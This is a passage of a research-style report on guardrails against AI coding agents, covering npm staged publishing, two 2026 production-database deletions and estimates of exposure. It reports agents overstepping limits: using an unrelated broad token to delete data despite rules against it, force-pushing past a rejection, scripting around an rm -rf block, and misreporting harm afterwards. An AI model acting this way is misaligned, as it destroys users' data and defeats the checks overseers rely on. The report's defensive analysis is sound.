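Staged publishing holds an npm release until a maintainer approves it on the website or through the command-line tool. The build workflow queues the release by running `npm stage publish` instead of `npm publish`. GitHub made the feature generally available on 22 May, eleven days after the TanStack attack, according to its *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). Since September, npm has also kept the approval button disabled until its malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing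 configurations for npm* (2026).

A workflow can use its identity token to submit a release to npm but not to approve one. If TanStack's workflow had been allowed only to stage releases, the 84 versions published in the attack would have stayed in the queue until a maintainer approved them.

The next table shows how combinations of npm's controls, as of December 2026, would apply to two mistakes an agent could make. It covers a package that has a registered release workflow with no environment that requires approval.

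| Controls on the package | Agent publishes from the laptop with a bypass token | Agent triggers the release workflow |
|---|---|---|
| 2FA on the maintainer's account; tokens allowed | Public at once | Public at once |
| 2FA; tokens disallowed | Refused | Public at once |
| Workflow can only stage releases; tokens allowed | Public at once | Waits for approval |
| Workflow can only stage releases; tokens disallowed | Refused | Waits for approval |

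Only the last row covers both mistakes. The third row should improve around January 2027, when the bypass token will be able to submit releases only to the queue.

npm's defaults now favor staging, but mainly for new setups. Trusted publishing configurations created since 3 September 2026 can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing. Those from before 20 May kept permission to publish directly, so existing users must change their settings to gain the protection. None of the studies cited here measures how many have done so. A count of packages that have staged at least one release would overstate the protection, because a package can also have a workflow that publishes directly.

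Since September a package can have up to ten registered workflows, and npm accepts a release if any one of them matches, so a single permissive workflow undermines the restrictions on the others. If a maintainer adds a staging workflow but leaves the old one in place, the old one can still publish directly. A separate permission, off by default, lets a workflow move labels such as "latest", which determines the version people get when they don't specify one. An agent that could trigger a workflow with this permission might point "latest" at an old version with known vulnerabilities, without publishing anything.

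The value of approval also depends on how carefully the maintainer reviews the release. The second factor proves that a person was present, but a maintainer who expects a release from an agent may approve it without opening the files. Projects that release several times a day are probably the most likely to approve by habit. The extra step also burdens them most, so they may be slow to adopt staging.

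## Incident reports: agents that met no guardrail

Two incidents from 2026 show what an agent can do when no control stops it, which surveys of disabled controls can't show. The owners of the deleted data published detailed accounts of both. In each incident, the agent had enough access to delete production data, and the owner recovered everything only because the provider had kept a copy that the owner couldn't see.

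### PocketOS: a token for managing web addresses

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies and keeps its data with the cloud provider Railway. On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk.

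The agent looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom web addresses, and he didn't know that it gave access to everything else in the account. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request. In nine seconds, the request deleted the production database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

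Railway's API carried out the deletion request immediately, without asking for confirmation. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges that customers who made the same deletion on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay in the API would have left plenty of time to cancel the deletion.

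Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that Crane's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed to manage the addresses of live services, and Abdelwahab lists no command-line token that can do that but can't delete data.

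The agent had also been given written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which news stories called a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the model produced it afterward in answer to a question. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that agents often misreport what they have done. In simulated incidents, the final message from agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. The evidence for the token and the request is better because Railway published the same command that Crane did.

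### How long PocketOS was without its data

Accounts disagree about the date of the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives 24 April, but a news story attached to that entry, *Report 7311* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", although 25 April was a Saturday. Crane posted that day and placed the deletion "yesterday afternoon", which would be 24 April. He also described rental customers arriving that Saturday morning to find no record of their bookings.

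The 30-hour figure in many reports comes from Crane's statement that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported this as "a 30-hour outage", and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, makes the same claim. By the time Crane posted, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The software was therefore down for less time than these reports suggest, though Crane didn't publish the exact length.

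PocketOS was missing three months of data for about two days, judging by when Crane announced the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) reports that he announced it on Sunday. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) dates the announcement to 27 April, a Monday, which fits if he posted late on Sunday in the United States.

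Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both told ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, while TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports "within an hour". Neither figure includes the wait beforehand. Crane's post quotes Cooper's reply to Crane's first public message, so Cooper apparently knew about the deletion well before the 30 minutes began.

Railway recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab. It keeps offsite copies of every customer's data in case of a disaster, and he said the old API route had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the website. The OECD entry still lists "significant data loss". Such mistakes are common in incident records. Wang and colleagues compared 253 records with the most detailed source they could open for each, and had to correct 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name.

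Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay and also applied a delay to backups. It also advertises a Guardrails feature that lets a workspace's administrators block certain actions by other members. When Abdelwahab wrote, the feature had only two policies, both about exposing services to the internet, so it would not have stopped this deletion.

### DataTalks.Club: a destroy command the owner approved

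DataTalks.Club runs free courses on data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), published a timeline of the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS with Terraform. Claude advised him to keep the site separate from the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, but he added it to that project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

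The deletion took several steps:

1. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the resources it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one assumed that nothing existed and began creating everything again. Claude Code was running without permission prompts. Grigorev stopped it, but by then it had made some duplicates.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had also asked to see the list first.
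3. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it over the new state file, and he didn't notice. Terraform's list now described the real production system.
4. The agent suggested running `terraform destroy` because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev agreed, and Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers.

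The missing state file only led to duplicates. Terraform could delete production only after the file was restored. Fortune (2026) left out this step and attributed the damage to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

Grigorev doesn't describe the AWS credential, but Terraform and the AWS command-line tool were both running on his computer with enough permission to remove everything. AWS accepted their ordinary deletion requests. He turned on deletion protection the next day, so the database presumably didn't have it before. With the setting on, AWS would have refused to delete the database, though probably not the servers and network. Grigorev acknowledges that someone could still remove these protections from the command line, but thinks the extra step would prevent accidents.

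Grigorev expected to restore that morning's 2 a.m. backup, but it had disappeared with the database. AWS lets the caller keep automated backups when deleting a managed database, so his statement to Rootly that deletion also removes the backups was too general. According to his timeline, the deletion request told AWS to delete everything.

AWS still had a copy that he couldn't see. To get quick help, he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. Support staff confirmed in about 40 minutes that the copy existed, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of student answers.

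He now keeps the state file in S3 and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He also exports backups to storage outside Terraform's control, and a nightly job restores the latest database backup and runs a query to check that it works. He told Rootly that the best protection would be to give a development agent no route to production, but he kept everything in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person.

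### Cases in which a service refused

Published accounts of a server-side guardrail refusing an agent are hard to find. The closest is a bug report about rtk, a tool that shortens the output of commands before a language model reads it. *rtk git push reports "ok (up-to-date)" when push is rejected* (Good First Issue, 2026) describes a push that GitHub's rulesets rejected but rtk reported as successful. The ruleset protected the branch, but an agent relying on rtk would have had no sign that the push had failed. The report doesn't identify who or what was pushing, so the refused push may not have come from an agent.

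In a developer's report published by the software company Karakun (2026), the request definitely came from an agent. When a push failed, Claude immediately retried it with `--force`, and the push went through. It overwrote only Claude's own earlier commit, so the developer lost no work. The developer had deliberately left the branches unprotected because they belonged to personal projects. Git's ordinary rejection is a weak check because the sender can override it with a command option. The developer now recommends branch protection as the first safeguard to set up.

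Blocks on the developer's own machine are even easier to avoid. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen a post in which someone blocked `rm -rf`, and OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead.

Wang and colleagues tested refusals under controlled conditions by rebuilding reported incidents as offline simulations. They added defenses taken from the reports or from the vendors' fixes, such as narrower credentials, spending caps and lists of allowed actions. With these defenses, harm occurred in 1% to 7% of sessions across the five models tested. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action so that it no longer matched the checks on the agent's tools and credentials, harm occurred in 10% to 43% of sessions, depending on the model. Requiring a simulated user to approve each action prevented all the harm, but the agents finished far fewer of their tasks.

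### Why refusals rarely become reports

When a guardrail works, the developer sees at most an error message, and the agent usually tries something else. Few people would post publicly about that, and incident catalogs would also leave it out. Wang and colleagues counted an event only if the agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, so a database deletion that AWS refused could not qualify.

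Even harmful events often go unreported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six conditions an event must meet to enter a public database: someone detects the harm, recognizes that AI caused it, records it and reports it, and then the report is picked up and judged in scope. Because an event must meet all six, the probabilities multiply. If a dramatic deletion had an 80% chance of meeting each condition and a minor one had a 40% chance, about 26% of the dramatic deletions would enter the database but only 0.4% of the minor ones, a 64-fold difference.

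Some harm goes unnoticed for months. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small test system on Azure. It chose an expensive database, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

GitHub records rejected pushes in each organization's private audit log. Elastic's *Several Failed Protected Branch Force Pushes by User*, a rule for security teams, searches that log for repeated rejections and treats them as a possible attack. Because an agent's requests carry the developer's name, even the organization may not know which rejected pushes involved an agent.

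Aviation has the same problem with less serious events. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) notes that reporting events less serious than accidents is voluntary or weakly enforced, and that interviews with pilots in Greece found that fear of blame keeps some from reporting. News coverage per fatal accident also rose between 1996 and 2017, even as those accidents became rarer. But aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting near misses, which coding agents lack. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends obtaining private audit data from organizations that run automated systems, because public incident databases overrepresent highly visible events.

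Companies may also leave incidents unreported to avoid blame. Crane and Grigorev both run small businesses and could publish their mistakes without asking a legal department. A large company would probably have more reasons to keep quiet, so its incidents may be missing from the record too.

### What the cases can show

A detailed case can show that a missing control mattered. Railway delayed deletions made through its website but not those made through its API. The customer noticed within minutes, so a delay would probably have prevented the loss. The argument is weaker for DataTalks.Club, where the agent could have turned off deletion protection itself.

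Repeated simulations provide stronger evidence of cause than a single case. Wang and colleagues ran agents with and without the hazard blamed in each report. The agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. These rates aren't estimates of how often agents cause harm in practice, because the researchers built each simulation around an incident that had already happened.

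A simulation can also fail to reproduce a real incident. The researchers simulated the one at DataTalks.Club, in which an agent ran `terraform destroy` with an old state file. Codex and Claude Code caused no harm in six sessions, and neither did the same models in six more sessions with the researchers' own software. Twelve harmless sessions don't rule out a failure rate of perhaps one in four. The researchers also note that reports of such deletions rarely include the conversation that led up to them, and Grigorev's account suggests that this conversation could matter a lot.

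Case reports can't show how often agents meet no guardrail. In these two invented situations, agents make the same number of dangerous requests, and the public sees the same number of incidents:

| | Most systems protected | Most systems unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests by agents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests a guardrail refuses | 900 | 100 |
| Requests that succeed | 100 | 900 |
| Share of successful requests that someone reports | 9% | 1% |
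| Incidents the public sees | 9 | 9 |

Collecting more reports doesn't show how often agents fail. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. The confirmed failures are about 3% of the issues, but that is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without a complaint.

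Growth in the number of reports is ambiguous for the same reason. Wang and colleagues' catalog lists 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. More people were using agents, agents were doing longer tasks, and journalists had learned to look for such stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that incident data usually reflect how people report events more than how often they occur.

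## Estimating how exposed a typical environment is

To estimate how many accidents to expect, a company needs to know how much work its agents do, how often they attempt something harmful and what their credentials allow, as well as the adoption rates. Researchers have measured some of these quantities, and a company can guess the others well enough for a rough estimate.

### The main rates side by side

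The last column gives a judgement about organizations that are actively writing software, because that is where agents work.

| Control | Population | Date of data | Rate | Likely rate in active organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any branch protection | npm repositories (Zahan and Williams) | Published 2025 | 14% | Higher, because 86.7% of these repositories were inactive |
| Rules against force pushes and branch deletion | Research-software repositories (Hegewald and Beyer) | April 2025 | 27% | Higher, for the same reason |
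| Any branch protection | Private repositories of Wiz customers | 2024 | 31% | Higher in busy repositories, lower in companies without security tools |
| Any branch protection | Enterprise repositories (Legit Security) | Mid-2023 to 2024 | 52% | Higher in busy repositories, lower in small companies |
| Deletion protection | Production databases | None | **No direct rate** | Unknown |
| Versioning | S3 buckets (Palo Alto Networks) | 2023 | 31% | Higher for important data |
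| Data perimeter set through an SCP | AWS customers of Datadog | September 2026 | 2.3% | Slightly lower, because the counting rule is loose |
| Keyless authentication only | AWS customers of Datadog that use GitHub Actions | September 2026 | 54% | Lower, because the count misses pipelines on companies' own machines |
| 2FA at login | PyPI accounts | Since January 2024 | 100% | The same, but uploads with a token skip it |
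| Trusted publishing | PyPI projects | December 2025 | About 6% | Higher, because it covers over 20% of uploads |
| 2FA | npm maintainers | 2019 | 9% | Much higher, because npm has since made 2FA mandatory for many |

The missing data on deletion protection probably exist. Datadog's *RDS instances should have deletion protection enabled* describes a rule that checks databases for the setting, but the company's yearly cloud report doesn't include the results.

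The closest substitute is Orca Security's *2026 State of AppSec Report* (2026), which counts problems in infrastructure code. Orca found that 51% of organizations had code that disabled backups for critical storage, and 71% had code that disabled versioning. The similarity between the 71% and the 2023 study's finding that 69% of buckets had no versioning is a coincidence, because Orca counts an organization if it has the problem anywhere, while the 2023 study counted individual buckets.

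Orca's denominator is also unclear. Orca found unencrypted storage in the infrastructure code of 84% of organizations, but only 75% of organizations manage infrastructure through code. Its percentages for infrastructure code therefore probably cover only the organizations that use it.

### From a rate to a number of accidents

The expected number of harmful actions in a year is:

**agent tasks × chance that a task attempts a harmful action × chance that the credential permits it × (1 − adoption rate)**

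The last factor is the share of resources without the guardrail. The formula covers one kind of accident at a time, so a company would use the share of branches without protection for force pushes and the share of databases without deletion protection for database deletions, then add the results.

A team of 20 developers who each give an agent four tasks on each of 250 working days would assign 20,000 tasks a year. If agents attempt a harmful action in one task in 10,000, and the credential permits half of those attempts, they would make two attempts a year, one of which would succeed if nothing blocked it.

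| Adoption rate | Expected harmful actions a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.86 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

The last column assumes that accidents happen independently of each other.

All three inputs are assumptions, though the number of tasks is easy to defend. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so four tasks a day, or 20 a week, would take about an hour each.

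### How often agents attempt something harmful

The assumption of 1 in 10,000 is much less certain. The best evidence from ordinary use is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 20,574 coding-agent sessions that developers had made public. It found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these, 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about 5 per 10,000 sessions. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

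These 11 events happened despite any limits on the agent's credentials and any guardrails, so there were probably more attempts. If the example's other assumptions held in those sessions, about 12 in 10,000 would have included an attempt. The team of 20 would then have about 11 hard-to-reverse events a year instead of 0.86. Many would be milder than losing a production database, and some, such as the deletion of uncommitted work, would happen on the developer's machine, where no server could block them.

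The count of 11 is uncertain. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 in 10,000 from chance alone. A language model rated the severity of each episode and agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. It rated the damage in 1,361 episodes as easy to reverse. If 1% of those were actually hard to reverse, the count would more than double. The count also leaves out damage that the developer never mentioned to the agent.

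*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a much higher rate in a laboratory test of agents on operations tasks whose instructions left out something important, such as which object to act on or how much to delete. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than the user intended. Few real requests are that vague. If one task in 1,000 were, agents would overstep in about 6 of every 10,000 tasks, though not every overstep does lasting harm.

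A third approach starts from how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified almost a million actions by agents that use its API, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Most of these were presumably intentional, such as sending an email to a customer. Tang and colleagues cite a set of terminal sessions that averaged about 59 actions each. At that length, agents would take roughly one irreversible action every two sessions, and the assumption of 1 in 10,000 would mean that about 1 in 4,700 irreversible actions was a harmful mistake.

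An average also hides large differences between projects. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with a hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without one. This suggests that the attempt rate depends mainly on how often agents meet a hazard. A hazard of that kind in just one task in 1,800 to 3,300 would be enough to produce one attempt in 10,000 tasks.

In some projects the hazard appears almost every day. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr. The agent was doing development work on the same database that the live site used. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident as a small project in which running the tests wiped production records, then asked agents to fix a bug. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, none of the 15 sessions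 lost any records. A developer with a project like that first one could expect to lose data within a few bug fixes, whatever the average across all projects.

### Which input matters most

Each input has the same mathematical weight, so halving any of the first three halves the result. But some inputs could plausibly be further from their example values than others. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from 14% adoption and 0.86 harmful actions a year.

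| Input | Low-risk value | Result | High-risk value | Result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000 | 0.04 | 200,000 | 8.6 | 200 |
| Chance of an attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.6 | 100 |
| Chance the credential permits it | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Adoption rate | 95% | 0.05 | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

The number of tasks has the widest range, but a company can count its own tasks, so the chance of an attempt is the most important unknown. An error in that chance could easily outweigh the difference between two surveys of branch protection, so treating 0.86 as a forecast would be a mistake.

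Adoption and credentials are easier for a company to change. Raising adoption from 14% to 50% prevents fewer than half of the accidents, because half of the resources are still open. Going from 95% to 99% prevents four fifths of the accidents that would still happen at 95%. Narrowing credentials so that the chance of one permitting the action falls from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the expected number of accidents to 0.17. Getting the same result through adoption alone would require raising it from 14% to about 83%.

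A company can also reduce attempts by removing hazards, for example by giving tests their own database. Wang and colleagues found that adding a warning after each tool output, naming the hazard and its consequence, reduced harm for all five models they tested. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, while branch protection blocks even a force push that nobody predicted.

### Why the rates can't be multiplied together

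The 14% rate for branch protection is for npm repositories, the 31% rate for versioning is for storage buckets, and the 6% rate for trusted publishing is for Python projects. Because none of these rates is for organizations, their product, about 0.3%, is not a meaningful estimate of the share of organizations that have all three.

A rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per repository or per organization. In its 2026 data, Wiz found that about 2% of repositories were public, but 54% of organizations on code hosts had at least one public repository.

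Even when two rates describe the same population, multiplying them gives the share with both controls only if the controls are independent. Otherwise, the rates only set upper and lower limits on that share. Controls probably aren't independent, because a company with a security team may turn on several at once, use templates that include them and answer to auditors who ask about all of them, while a company without a security team may have no controls at all.

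Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies are well run and have an 80% chance of having each of two controls, while the other 800 have a 5% chance of having each.

| | 200 well-run companies | 800 other companies | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a given control | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Have both | 64% | 0.25% | 13% |
| Have neither | 4% | 90% | 73% |

Multiplying the overall rates would predict 4% with both controls and 64% with neither. Both actual shares are higher, so surveying controls one at a time makes protection look more evenly spread than it is.

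The evidence for clustering is fairly weak. The strongest link in the npm data, between code review and the number of contributors, was moderate, and those data cover only repositories. None of the studies cited here measures how often the same organization protects all of its code, cloud data and packages.

The exposure formula has a similar weakness, because it multiplies averages. Imagine that half of the 20,000 tasks happen in careful teams and half in careless ones:

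| | Careful teams | Careless teams | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per 10,000 tasks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Chance the credential permits it | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Share of resources unprotected | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Expected harmful actions a year | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.5 if calculated from the averages |

The true total is 0.925, nearly twice the figure from the averages, and careless teams account for almost all of it. The formula is therefore likely to give too low a total for an industry if hazards, broad credentials and missing guardrails occur together. It works better for a single team that knows its own values.

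### A solo open-source maintainer

Many people who use agents work alone. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) examined 11,427 public repositories with instruction files for the Cursor editor. Of these, 68.5% had one contributor and only 3.4% had more than ten. On PyPI, organization accounts manage 9,059 projects, about 1% of the total.

Two-factor login is almost certainly on if the maintainer publishes to PyPI, because the registry requires it. Branch protection is probably off, even though it is free for public repositories on GitHub. The 14% rate in the npm data includes many small projects, but even the highest estimate for active repositories is only about half. If it is on, GitHub's default exemption for administrators would also cover the agent, because a solo maintainer has admin access. Trusted publishing is probably off unless the project releases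 often. Confidence is high for two-factor login and moderate for the rest.

The most serious gap is a publishing token on the laptop, because a force push is usually easier to repair than a faulty release.

### A startup on a managed platform

A small company that rents its servers and database from a provider such as Railway mostly has the guardrails that the provider turned on. Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, so a startup there has a protection that PocketOS lacked in April 2026. On AWS, stored files probably have no versioning by default, and a database that an agent creates probably has no deletion protection.

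Branch protection is probably on if the startup uses GitLab. GitHub's free plan doesn't offer it for private repositories, and startups on GitHub's paid plans probably use it less often than the Wiz customers in the table, who have bought a security product. Organization-wide cloud policies are unlikely when one person runs everything in a single account, as at DataTalks.Club.

Confidence in all of this is low. The vendors' surveys provide little information about small companies, so the provider's documentation is better evidence than any adoption rate.

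### A large company with central cloud policies

A large company probably has single sign-on and manages its cloud accounts together, and confidence in this is fairly high. Each practice is common among Datadog's AWS customers. Not all of those customers are large, but large companies have the most reason to adopt both.

The repositories for a typical organization's main products probably have branch protection, though Legit Security's data suggest that many other repositories don't. Confidence is moderate for the main products and low for any particular repository.

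Central policies could stop an agent from deleting databases, but the evidence doesn't show how often they do. Companies write SCPs for many purposes, and one that limits which regions staff can use would not prevent a deletion. Datadog recommends an SCP that blocks the creation of long-lived access keys, which would also stop an agent from creating a credential that outlasts its session.

A typical environment almost certainly has agents, since most of the enterprises Wiz studied have an AI coding assistant. The agents' credentials might be broad. Orca found a policy granting full administrator rights in the infrastructure code of 60% of organizations, although a single such policy was enough for an organization to be counted, and developers' laptops may never use it.

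The following values are illustrative guesses for the three environments, with one attempt per 10,000 tasks in each.

| | Solo maintainer | Startup | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Agent tasks a year | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance the credential permits the action | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of resources unprotected | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Expected harmful actions a year | 0.08 | 0.32 | 6 |
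| Per developer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

With these values, the solo maintainer would have an accident about once every 12 years and the startup about once every three. The large company would have one every two months, even though each of its developers is less than a tenth as likely to cause one as a developer at the startup. A company of that size could have regular accidents and still have better controls than most.

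### Why low adoption may overstate the risk

Abandoned repositories lower the measured rates of branch protection, so excluding them reduces the estimate of harm. The scans suggest that a fifth to a half of active public repositories have branch protection. In the example, this would reduce the estimate from 0.86 harmful actions a year to 0.8 if a fifth are protected, or 0.5 if half are.

Backups do more to reduce data loss. If a company could recover from nine accidents in ten, expected permanent losses at 14% adoption would fall from 0.86 to about 0.09 a year. It would still have the outages, as PocketOS did. Orca's figures suggest that many organizations don't back up all their critical storage.

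Some agents also have narrow credentials or close supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. But supervision may weaken as users gain experience. New Claude Code users let the tool run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching for problems instead of approving each step.

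### Why adoption figures may understate the risk

A guardrail counts as adopted even if it exempts the person whose credentials the agent uses. Suppose a company protects 95% of its repositories, but 30% of its agents' tasks run with exempt administrator credentials. The guardrail then covers only 66.5% of attempts, and the expected number of harmful actions rises from 0.05 to 0.34 a year, nearly seven times as many. At 14% adoption, the same exemption would raise the number only from 0.86 to 0.90, so exemptions matter most to companies that appear well protected.

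Administrator access seems common. Orca found that 23% of organizations had three or more repository administrators, which it considers too many. The true share is higher if its total included organizations that had never connected a code host. Some credentials can also switch the guardrail off, as with deletion protection on AWS, so a high adoption rate doesn't help against an agent that responds to a refusal by disabling the guardrail.

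Agents can also do damage through resources that a survey never examined. The PocketOS agent used a token created to manage web addresses, which no scan of branch rules or databases would have found. Such a scan would also miss old publishing tokens on maintainers' laptops. Tang and colleagues found that terminal agents were especially likely to cause damage outside the code they were editing. Among episodes with system damage, 31% of terminal episodes affected the wider project, compared with 13% in code editors, and 8% affected outside systems, compared with 2%.
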